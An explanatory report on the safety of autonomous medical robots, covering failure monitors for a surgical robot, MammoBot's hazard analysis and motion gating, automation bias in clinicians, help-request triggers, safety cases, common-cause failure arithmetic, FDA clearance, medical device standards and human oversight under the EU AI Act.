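A separate monitor could help. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) notes that a policy's own confidence is not enough to detect its failures, and proposes a monitor based on a world model, a network that learns how a scene normally develops. Such a monitor might detect that the tissue isn't moving as it should, but it would probably miss a neat clip on the wrong tube, because that looks like normal surgery.

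The most reliable check for that error is a person who knows the anatomy. The surgeon could mark both tubes on the screen before the robot starts, and software outside the two policies could track the marks and keep the jaws open anywhere else. This would be a small version of Mako's boundary, with the same weakness. If the tissue slid 3 mm and the marks didn't, the software would let the jaws close in the wrong place. It would at least have to keep the jaws open whenever it lost track of a mark.

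### Stopping after a clip or a cut

Mako has a fairly simple safe state during the cut. The saw stops, and the bone stays as it is while the surgeon checks the plan. Removing too much bone is harder to correct than removing too little, which another cut can fix, so when in doubt a designer can set the boundary slightly shallow.

Stopping SRT-H is more complicated, because the best response changes from one second to the next.

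| When the robot stops | If it holds still | If it lets go and withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first clip closes | The gripper may pull on the tissue as the patient breathes | Nothing permanent has happened |
| Clips in place, tube still whole | The gripper may still pull on the tissue | A surgeon can check the clips and continue |
| Scissors partly closed on the tube | The blades stay in a partly cut tube | The clips have to hold back blood or bile |
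| Tube cut, clips holding | The gripper may pull on the tissue or the clips | Usually safe |
| Tube cut, a clip slipping | Blood or bile escapes | Blood or bile still escapes, but a surgeon has room to work |

In the last row, the patient can get worse even if the robot stops perfectly. The safe state therefore has to include a person who is ready to close the artery and has an instrument that can reach it.

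The sequence of steps already gives some protection. SRT-H puts two clips close together at the bottom of each tube and one at the top, and cuts only when all three are on. It also returns to its starting position after every clip and cut, and relaxes its pull on the gallbladder to avoid tearing it. These would be good times to pause, and people are often there anyway to load a clip or change a tool.

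Approval at the starting position comes too early to catch a bad aim because the instrument hasn't reached the tube yet. It would be better to ask for approval once the open jaws are around the tube and the surgeon can see exactly what they will close on. If each confirmation takes ten seconds, confirming all six clips and both cuts would add 80 seconds to the procedure, while confirming only the first clip on each tube and both cuts would add 40.

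Self-correction can't replace this pause. The high-level policy checks the scene every three seconds, so if the scissors close in one second, the whole cut can happen between checks. Krieger says the supervising surgeon can always stop the robot and take over, but the blades may have cut through the tube by then.

Taking over can also be slow. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a surgeon was controlling a robot during a gallbladder operation on a live pig when the console stopped receiving updates about the state of the arms. The team had to restart the software, which interrupted the 32.5-minute session for 3.7 minutes. If a clip were slipping off an artery during such an interruption, the surgeon would need to reach it with ordinary instruments rather than wait for the restart.

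## A mammography support robot and the limits of human confirmation

A surgeon who approves each clip before the jaws close protects the patient only if they look properly and answer at the right moment. People will sometimes do neither, and designers can plan for that. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) planned for such failures in MammoBot, a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They looked for moments when a radiographer, a patient or the software could act too soon, too late or on wrong information, and rewrote the robot's requirements to block those actions.

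### Holding a patient for a breast X-ray

A mammogram requires the patient to hold an awkward posture, in some views with one arm raised. Many wheelchair users and other people with little upper-body strength can't do this, and a radiographer can't hold them in place because of the radiation. MammoBot has two robotic arms that support the patient under her arms. Force sensors in the robot's wrists measure how hard it pushes, and thermal cameras track her posture without taking recognisable pictures.

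Tests with a 50 kg mannequin suggested that a robotic arm for this job must carry 8 to 14 kg, depending on the patient. An ultrasound robot can usually lift its probe away when something goes wrong, but MammoBot may be supporting part of the patient's weight.

A session has three X-ray views. For each view, the robot estimates the patient's posture and plans a movement, the radiographer approves the plan, the arms move, and the radiographer takes the X-ray. The radiographer or the patient can stop the arms by voice or with a control. MammoBot is still a prototype. The team has tried it on a mannequin and on one of its researchers in front of a mock X-ray machine.

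### SHARD and STPA

In SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), analysts draw a process as a flowchart and look for possible deviations at each step using five guide words: omission (it doesn't happen), commission (it happens when it shouldn't), early, late, and value (it happens with the wrong data or amount). At the X-ray step, "early" means an exposure before the patient is still, and "value" means the wrong exposure settings. For each deviation, the analysts record causes, effects, protections, a recommended change and a hazard level, which runs from "annoyance" to "high". Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts did this analysis together for MammoBot.

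Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how commands become unsafe in context. It treats people and software as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. It can be unsafe to omit a command, to give one when the situation doesn't call for it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. For example, a command to move the robot's arms is right once the patient has settled but dangerous two seconds earlier, even if every part of the robot works. The analysts then ask why someone would give the command too early, for example because of an unclear screen.

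Stefanakos and colleagues applied STPA only to the actions of people, since SHARD had already covered technical faults. They found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers and patients and rated 19 of them "high". Separating the two groups is useful because they need different remedies. A radiographer who approves a plan too early may need a clearer screen, while a patient in pain who struggles to speak needs an easy way to stop the arms.

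### From an early "OK" to a revised requirement

Suppose a patient is still shifting in her wheelchair when the radiographer, who is running late, marks her as ready. The radiographer also accepts the estimate of her posture shown on the screen. The robot plans a movement from a position she is about to leave, and its arms start to lift before she expects it.

The analysis contains an entry for each stage of this accident, all rated "high".

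| What goes wrong | Where the analysis records it | Recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| The radiographer records "OK" too soon | SHARD, "Patient OK?", early | Wait for stable readings and the patient's agreement |
| The radiographer accepts an unsettled posture | STPA, unsafe control action 8, caused by over-trust in automation | Require confirmation that the posture is stable |
| The arms move before the checks finish | SHARD, "Perform arm positioning", early | Keep the motors off until the patient, posture and operator checks pass |

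The original posture requirement (R4) was for the robot to help the patient reach and keep a position to within 5 mm, but it didn't specify when the robot could start. The revised version permits movement only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time, and requires the arms to pause if the posture becomes unstable. R10 originally required the robot to detect fatigue or discomfort with sensors. It now also requires the radiographer to check on the patient before each X-ray and each major repositioning, and the patient to agree where possible. Under a new requirement (R20), no single user action can start a movement or an X-ray.

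Together with the rest of the revised list, these changes amount to a rule for the motors:

arms may move = posture stable AND plan valid AND patient ready AND radiographer approves

If the radiographer in the example presses the button early, the first condition is false and nothing happens.

### Gates, waiting times and renewed checks

Engineers call this gating, which means that the next step stays locked until its conditions hold. MammoBot's original requirements specified a response to the radiographer's commands in under a second. That limit now applies only after the gate has opened, because a fast response to a premature command is the hazard that gating is meant to prevent. Requests to stop are exempt from gating and have their own high-priority channel.

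A stabilisation period makes the robot wait after the patient changes posture. Stefanakos and colleagues don't give its length. Suppose the robot accepts a posture that has stayed within 5 mm for two seconds. A tired patient who is sinking at 1 mm per second moves only 2 mm in that time and passes the check, but three seconds later she reaches the 5 mm limit. The robot therefore has to keep checking after it accepts the posture, as the revised R4 requires.

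After an interruption, the robot must recheck the posture, the plan and the patient's readiness (R23). Otherwise, a patient could call "stop" and move 3 cm to relieve a sore shoulder, and the robot's arms could then resume a path that the software had calculated for her old position.

Some checks must also be impossible to bypass. Software called the safety executive tests the conditions before any movement or X-ray, and a manual override can't skip it. This protects the patient from a hurried radiographer but not from a wrong sensor reading. If the thermal cameras mistake a slumped posture for a stable one, the safety executive will still allow the movement or X-ray.

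Two of the requirements need more work. R24 lists four conditions that must all hold at once, but as worded, it locks only the X-ray, while the accompanying text describes it as restricting movement too. R25, the more worrying of the two, requires the robot to go into a posture with low force and low rigidity after a fault or an interruption, before anyone steps in. A patient leaning on the arms could then lose her support, which the same analysis rates as a high hazard. It would probably be safer for the robot to hold her still until staff have taken her weight.

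The study refines requirements but does not demonstrate safety. Stefanakos and colleagues changed all 19 original requirements and added eight, using a model of the procedure and expert judgement, and they describe the results as inputs to later testing. Nobody has measured how often radiographers approve too early or whether the gates would stop them.

In their table of common errors, they also recommend that the system "require human confirmation" to protect against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. But a radiographer who trusts the robot too much will also trust it too much when confirming. The table's other protection, independent monitoring, is more promising.

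### Readers who follow wrong advice

The best-known measurement of automation bias in medical imaging comes from mammography. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were correct in order to build trust, while 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

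| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare readers' accuracy with correct suggestions to their accuracy with wrong ones, so the drop includes both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones.

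A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. The loss may be smaller than in the mammography experiment because participants had already committed to an answer, but the tasks and comparisons differ too much to be sure.

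An average can hide this harm. If the AI were wrong in one case in ten, these figures would give a net gain of 11.6 points:

0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8 = 11.6

Although a hospital would reasonably call that a success, human confirmation of a robot's plan is meant for the one case in ten when the machine is wrong, so its value depends on what people do then. Suppose a robot proposes a bad movement in ten of 1,000 scans. If staff caught bad movements as often as the very experienced readers resisted bad suggestions, about five would still go ahead, compared with about eight at the inexperienced readers' rate.

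People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet), examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A nurse working with a robot could similarly dismiss a genuine request for help. Training people simply to distrust the machine could therefore replace excessive trust with unwarranted rejection.

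Sometimes the AI changes only how sure people feel. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising their assessments. When they changed their confidence but not the category, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A green "posture stable" light could similarly make a radiographer feel surer without looking at the patient again.

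### Approving a movement instead of a picture

Reading a mammogram with AI advice is like approving a robot's plan in that a machine offers an answer that is usually right, and a person has to notice when it is wrong. The tasks differ in other ways, which makes it hard to predict whether people would do better or worse with a robot.

In some ways, the robot's supervisor is better placed than a radiologist to catch an error. A radiographer can see the patient, ask her how she feels and stop the arms when they start to go the wrong way, whereas a radiologist who accepts a wrong category gets no such warning.

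Other differences make approval harder. A reader can examine a mammogram, but the radiographer has to imagine how the patient's shoulder will respond to a movement that hasn't happened yet. The patient is also waiting in an uncomfortable position, which pressures the radiographer to approve quickly. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A robot in routine use should make errors much less often, which gives staff less practice at refusing.

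Evidence is limited even for ultrasound. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

A robotics team could fill the gap by adapting the design of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI had made at least one false finding in half the scans. The robotics team could replace the scans with proposed movements, half of them planned from the wrong posture, to measure how much the robot's proposal influences the person approving it.

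### Robots that ask for help

An escalation policy requires less attention from people because the robot alerts them when they need to pay attention. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested such a policy on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, which had to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five neural networks each proposed a movement. If the disagreement between the proposals didn't fall enough after the first step, the robot prompted a person to take over and finish the task by remote control.

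Without requests for help, the robot failed in 21 of 40 trials (52.5%). With requests based on disagreement about position, it failed in two (5%). The robot requested help in 19 of the 21 trials that needed it, but also in four of the 19 that didn't. Adding disagreement about rotation caught one more failure and raised the number of unnecessary requests to nine.

Thresholds that work for one task may not suit another. In ten trials of a two-armed task, the position rule triggered seven requests when only one was necessary. The rotation rule triggered one request, in the trial that needed it.

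These results are good evidence that a robot can recognise some of its own failures early. They don't show whether a person would have noticed the failures without a prompt, or how well a distracted surgeon would take over. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) proposes a similar handover, in which control returns to the surgeon when the software encounters an unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't test the surgeon's response either. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* describes the nearest experiment on that question, in which 15 licensed drivers used a da Vinci surgical console to take over driving a simulated car after true and false alarms.

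People differ in when they choose to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of exploration robots, novices intervened early, while people with more experience waited until the robot met an obstacle. The experts then guided it away from trouble more reliably. Waiting that long does little harm in a tunnel, but it could injure a patient if the obstacle MammoBot meets is their shoulder.

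A doctor may also have very little time to respond. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers a wire and a catheter through the veins of the head, along a route that doctors use to implant electrodes. A separate network estimates the risk that the attempt will fail within the next 20 control steps. In simulation, it gave a warning before 99.3% to 100% of failures and raised false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of successful runs. The median warning came about three seconds before the failure, which would leave a doctor little time to understand the problem and act.

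Those detection rates may overstate how well the network predicts failures. Its inputs include how much of the run has elapsed, so if most of the simulated failures were runs that timed out, it could have predicted them largely from that input.

It did worse with a real robot in plastic models of the veins. The robot reached its target in 14 of 20 runs, but the average estimated risk passed the 50% warning threshold during many of the successful runs on the harder route. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest differences in movement, timing or image tracking as the cause. Elapsed time could be part of the cause, since successful runs with the slower real robot used a larger share of the time allowed.

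### Nineteen useful requests and 98 unnecessary ones

A trigger can look accurate and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans need help, and a trigger catches 95% of them but also fires on 10% of the rest:

useful requests = 0.95 × 20 = 19

unnecessary requests = 0.10 × 980 = 98

The robot makes 117 requests, of which 16% are genuine, and misses one scan that needed help. More generally, if a share p of scans needs help, and the trigger fires on a share s of those and a share f of the others, the genuine share of requests is:

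sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Because p is small, f has a large effect. Catching every scan that needs help would add one useful request, while halving f would remove 49 unnecessary ones.

The next table applies published detection rates to the same 1,000 scans. It is only illustrative, because none of the triggers comes from a scanning robot and the tests contained far more failures than routine use should.

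| Trigger | Useful requests | Unnecessary requests | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Thompson and colleagues, position only | 18 | 206 | 8% |
| Thompson and colleagues, position and rotation | 19 | 464 | 4% |
| Robertshaw and colleagues, simulation, harder route in unfamiliar veins | 20 | 65 | 23% |

The workload in the worked example is modest, since with 20-minute scans one robot would make a request about every three hours. The bigger danger is that staff learn that five requests in six are false and start dismissing genuine ones. If they dismissed one genuine request in five, only 15 of the 20 patients who need help would get it. A trigger that caught 90% of these patients and fired on 3% of the others would make 18 useful requests and 29 unnecessary ones. If staff then dismissed only one genuine request in 20, 17 patients would get help, even though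 the trigger is less sensitive.

Thompson and colleagues include this trade-off in the quantity they want to minimise:

missed failures + q × unnecessary requests

Here q is the chance that an unnecessary request causes a failure elsewhere, for example by drawing a nurse away from another patient. With one missed failure and 98 unnecessary requests, the requests do more harm than the miss if q is above about 1%.

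Confirmations that the robot requires every time turn up a problem even less often. A radiographer using MammoBot has to confirm the posture, the plan, the patient's wellbeing and the X-ray for each of three views, which comes to about 12 approvals per patient. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a problem that shows up at one of these checks, the radiographer should refuse 20 times in 12,000, or once in 600. Approving would be correct so often that it could easily become a habit.

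### Better requests and better defaults

Giving people a better summary is one way to improve these decisions. EmbodiedUS-FS sends staff a short account of the failure and some options. Under MammoBot's revised requirements, the screen should show the robot's state, the remaining checks and the reason for any delay, and should mark an uncertain posture estimate as provisional. These are sensible responses to the misunderstandings that STPA found, but nobody has tested whether they change what radiographers do.

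Evidence from image reading suggests that labels alone may not be enough. The review for sonographers describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Showing the radiographer something to check, such as the planned path drawn over the patient's current outline, would probably help more than adding the word "provisional".

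The evidence for making fewer requests is better, although it comes from outside medicine. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged exploration robot while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules (such as "hardly any movement for 12 seconds"), and one with alerts from a trained policy. The policy had learned to send alerts when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

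| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |

Both kinds of alert lowered the workload, presumably because people no longer had to watch the robot all the time. The learned policy did so with fewer interruptions. Recovery after an alert was also slightly faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

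Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful alerts per session with fixed rules and seven with the learned policy. The policy may have dropped one useful alert along with about five unhelpful ones, or the robot may have needed less help. Missing one useful alert is acceptable for an exploration robot, but harder to accept in a clinical one. A clinical robot also shouldn't withhold an alert just because help is unlikely to get the task moving again. If a patient is in pain, someone needs to know even if nobody can complete the scan.

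Independent evidence addresses automation bias more directly. MammoBot's R20 calls for "multi-step or multi-source" confirmation, and multiple sources are a much stronger check than multiple steps. A radiographer who has misread the screen will probably press a second button as readily as the first. A second source can contradict the first, as long as it doesn't share the same weakness. SRT-H's two policies do share one, because both rely on the endoscope. For MammoBot, the patient's answer or the force sensors could reveal that the thermal cameras have misjudged the patient's posture.

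The radiographer can also be an independent source by judging the posture before the screen displays the robot's estimate. The radiography experiment used this order and found a fairly small loss from wrong advice, but it didn't compare this order with showing the AI's answer first. A trial with a robot could compare the two orders with little effort.

The last remedy, making the robot stop by default, protects against a slow or absent reply but not against a careless "yes". It also works only if the robot has a harmless way to wait. Robertshaw and colleagues programmed their robot to pull the wire back automatically when the estimated risk stayed above 80% for six control steps in a row. They ran no matched tests without the withdrawal, so they can't tell whether it helped. They warn that it could prolong the procedure, make the wire touch the vessel wall repeatedly, or interrupt an attempt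 that was about to recover. If the risk estimate is unreliable, the robot could pull the wire back during a run that was going well, then pass it through the same stretch of the patient's vein again for no benefit.

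## What approval and a safety case must show

MammoBot's designers specified what the robot must do and left it to later tests to prove that it does. A hospital needs that proof before it lets a robot press on patients. Engineers often organise the proof as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start from one claim, split it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

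A safety case for a robot that scans the abdomen might claim that, with an adult patient and trained staff in the room, the robot injures the patient by pressing too hard in fewer than one scan in 10,000 (an illustrative figure). This claim doesn't cover children, missed diagnoses or scans without staff in the room, so each would need its own argument.

### Evidence for one claim

| Part of the argument | Evidence it needs | A finding that would break it |
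|---|---|---|
| Injury threshold | Force, duration and contact area at which the intended patients start to feel pain or bruise | Patients on blood thinners bruise at half the assumed force |
| Sensors | Comparison with an independent scale, in every arm pose and after hours of use | The reading drifts 3 N too low |
| Delay | The slowest retreat, with the computer under full load | One retreat in 500 takes a whole second |
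| Software | Proof or tests that no plan, setting or restart can raise the force ceiling | A planning error lifts the limit from 10 to 30 N |
| Safe state | Force on a breathing patient after a stop, a power cut or a lost signal | The locked arm presses harder with each breath |
| Staff response | Timed trials with staff doing their usual work | The nurse is busy with another patient |
| Monitoring after release | Peak force from every scan, and a follow-up question to patients | Bruises appear at home and nobody asks about them |

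The right-hand column matters because a safety case that lists only supporting evidence is closer to an advertisement.

The injury threshold is the hardest part to establish, since researchers can't press on volunteers until they bruise. They can instead measure the force at which pain starts and use it as a cautious substitute. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, takes a similar approach and allows a steady 110 N on the abdomen and 140 N on a hand, far above the forces in an ordinary ultrasound scan. Those limits are for healthy adults at work, so designers can infer very little from them about what is safe for a patient with an inflamed bowel.

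Once the designer has a threshold, the overshoot formula gives a force budget. Suppose the threshold is 20 N, the robot retreats at 12 N, the sensor may read 1 N too low, and the abdomen has a stiffness of 1 N/mm. If the abdomen rises at 20 mm per second and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the peak is:

12 + 1 + (1 × 20 × 0.2) = 17 N

That leaves 3 N to spare below the 20 N limit. If the patient coughs and the abdomen rises at 80 mm per second, the force peaks at 29 N and the claim fails. To stay under 20 N, the robot would have to respond within 0.09 seconds. The safety case therefore needs measurements of how fast patients move, which the manufacturer can't get from the robot's specifications.

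### Layers that fail together

Suppose the robot's force supervisor misses one dangerous push in 100, and a nurse watching the force display also misses one in 100. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, one dangerous push in 10,000 gets past both.

But the supervisor and the display use the same force sensor. Let p be the rate at which each layer misses, and β the share of each layer's misses that come from a cause they have in common, such as a sensor that reads too low. The joint rate is then approximately:

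P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 900. When a tenth of the failures share a cause, the pair is about 11 times as likely to fail together as simple multiplication would give.

| Share of failures in common | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
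| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

At 10%, a third layer with the same weakness hardly helps. A mechanical clutch that doesn't use the sensor would help much more, even if it were unreliable. If it failed to stop one in ten of the pushes that got past the other two layers, for reasons unrelated to their failures, the joint failure rate would fall from one in 925 to one in 9,250.

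These are rates per dangerous push. If such a push occurs in one scan in five, unrelated failures would injure one patient in 50,000 scans, well within the claimed limit. If 10% of failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), the robot would injure a patient about once in 4,600 scans, more than twice the limit. Whether the robot meets the limit therefore depends on β, which designers can easily leave out because nobody has measured it.

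### Thirty thousand scans

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the injury rate is at most one in 10,000 scans requires about 30,000 scans without an injury. If one injury occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,400 scans, and if two occur, to about 63,000.

Imaging Technology News reports more than 5,400 ARTHUR scans, well short of 30,000. Even if none of them had injured anyone, the upper bound on the injury rate would be about one in 1,800 scans. Scans of hands also can't support a safety claim about scans of abdomens. At ARTHUR's average pace since 2022, about 1,350 scans a year, it would take 22 years to reach 30,000.

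The bound also assumes that staff hear about and record every injury. If they record only half, 30,000 scans without a recorded injury support a bound of one in 5,000. Changing the force software partway through weakens the evidence further, because scans with the old version may not predict how the new one will behave.

### Breaking the robot on purpose

Other tests can fill part of the gap by splitting the claim into pieces that are easier to measure.

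In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure and watch what the robot does. They might freeze the force reading, subtract 3 N from it, delay it by half a second, or give the planner the wrong body part. Suppose component tests show that the force signal cuts out in at most one scan in 1,000. If the robot retreats safely in all 3,000 deliberate cut-outs, it fails to retreat in at most about one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper limit of roughly one dangerous cut-out per million scans. At 30 seconds each, the 3,000 trials take 25 hours instead of 22 years.

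Fault injection can also estimate β. If subtracting 3 N from the sensor reading makes both the supervisor and the nurse fail, the engineers have found a shared cause. But the method covers only the faults that someone thought to inject. Engineers are likely to test a frozen reading, but they can easily overlook a slow drift that begins after the third patient of the morning.

Simulation is good for searching through combinations of events, such as a patient coughing just as the robot restores contact. Engineers can run a million simulated scans and repeat the worst hundred on a phantom. But all the simulated scans rely on the same model of the patient, so if the model makes the tissue too soft, every scan will underestimate the force.

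According to Today's Medical Developments, ROPCA could concentrate its regulatory work on the scanning application because ARTHUR's arm was certified. A safety case can reuse component tests as evidence for the arm's brakes and sensors, but not for the contact limits.

### What 510(k) clearance establishes

Under section 510(k) of American device law, a manufacturer must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA "clears" devices that meet this standard and reserves "approval" for a stricter route, mostly for high-risk devices, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety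 and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

Showing equivalence means comparing a new device with a predicate device, which doesn't establish an injury rate. The comparison works well when the new device can hurt people only in the ways the predicate can. It works less well for an ultrasound robot, because with an ordinary scanner a sonographer applies the pressure and feels the patient flinch.

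The FDA record places ARTHUR under regulation 892.1560, for ultrasonic pulsed echo imaging systems. Innolitics' *ARTHUR* (2026), which republishes FDA data, lists the device as class II, the middle of three risk classes. The regulation describes a device that sends sound into the body to locate the boundaries between tissues. It allows for supports and accessories but doesn't mention a machine that moves the probe by itself. FDA reviewers may well have examined ROPCA's force tests, and a hospital should ask to see the same results.

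The De Novo route, which Aletta took, doesn't require a predicate. The FDA can write controls for the new type of device, and later devices can use the first one as their predicate. This route is attractive for a robot that chooses its own contact force because the controls could include a force test.

### The standards and the missing number

Manufacturers support their applications with international standards. Six of them bear on the claim about pressing.

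| Standard | Subject | What it requires or advises |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 | Medical electrical equipment | No unacceptable risk in normal use or after any single fault |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Find hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, then keep checking after release |
| IEC 62304 | Software | Stricter development and testing where a failure could cause serious harm |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability | Find foreseeable user errors and test the interface with real users |
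| IEC 60601-1-8 | Alarms | Set priority by how bad the harm is and how fast it develops |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Degree of autonomy | Guidance on describing autonomy and managing its risks |

The single-fault rule already addresses part of the shared-failure problem. A stuck force sensor counts as one fault, even if it defeats three layers of protection. A robot therefore fails the rule if all its protections depend on that sensor and the resulting force could injure someone.

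IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to assume that their software will fail, however unlikely that seems, when they decide how strictly to develop it. They may consider protection outside the software, so a clutch that reliably limits the force could justify a less strict safety class.

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer should reduce risk first by making the design itself safer, then by adding protective measures, and only then through warnings and training. A soft probe holder therefore ranks above a force alarm, and both rank above a leaflet telling patients to speak up.

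Usability tests are usually small. FDA guidance recommends at least 15 people from each user group. Even if all 15 nurses in a test stop the robot in time, the true failure rate could still be 18%. Such a test is much better for finding a confusing screen than for estimating how often a tired nurse will miss an alarm.

The alarm standard has a category for harm that develops too quickly for a person to correct by hand. Excess force from a cough belongs in this category, since it can peak within a fraction of a second. The robot therefore has to retreat by itself, even if it also raises an alarm of the highest priority.

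IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It divides autonomy into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. These functions describe a robot better than a single autonomy level does. Aletta performs all four, whereas Focalist leaves the choice of target to the doctor.

None of the six gives a maximum contact force for an ultrasound probe. The manufacturer chooses this limit and justifies it in its risk file, which hospitals rarely see.

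### Software that changes after clearance

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes a cleared robot needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it documents its reasons for not submitting one and keeps them on file. ROPCA would probably need a new 510(k) to make ARTHUR's probe land twice as fast, but it would not need one to correct a spelling mistake on the screen.

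The FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new submission. ARTHUR's record shows no authorised plan, so ROPCA has to assess each change under the ordinary rule.

This kind of plan suits an image-scoring network that improves with more data, because the manufacturer can rerun the same test images and compare the scores. Contact control also needs a physical test. A new version could pass every image test and still respond 0.1 seconds more slowly because it needs more computation. Repeating the 25 hours of fault injection for each version would reveal the delay.

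### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the manufacturer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

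Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require human confirmation before each movement. A robot that a nurse can stop at any time could comply, and the article sets no limit on how long the robot may take to stop. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but does not require a trial of whether they resist it.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a regulated medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendments narrowed "safety component" to exclude software that serves only convenience, automation or efficiency. But software still counts if its failure would endanger someone, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so a manufacturer can't avoid high-risk classification by calling a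 robot's motion controller a convenience feature.

A simple shield with a fixed force limit probably isn't an AI system, because the Act's definition covers software that infers its outputs and not rules that a person wrote in full. The Act would cover the shield only as part of a robot that also contains AI.

### What the 2026 reforms change

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices, including Article 14, by a year to 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay within the Act. The Omnibus moved only machinery to a separate list of products to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly.

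| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining AI Act duties with existing product rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring after release |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |

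The deadline of 2 August 2027 could affect the human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Under a new paragraph in Article 2, the Commission may limit specific duties, including human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection, provided the limits do not reduce protection overall. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) requires risk control and usable design but has no article on human oversight, so the Commission would have to explain what replaces Article 14.

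According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the August 2028 date may keep selling that model without the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. ARTHUR, which has been on the European market since 2022, could benefit. Orrick notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots in public hospitals.

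Under this transition, a manufacturer that redesigns its force control to make it safer might trigger the full set of duties, while a competitor that keeps an old design does not.

A separate reform of device law could change the position again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) would have moved medical devices to the same list as machinery. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would then have had to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed device rules. Parliament and the Council rejected the move when they agreed the Omnibus in May 2026, but the device reform continued.

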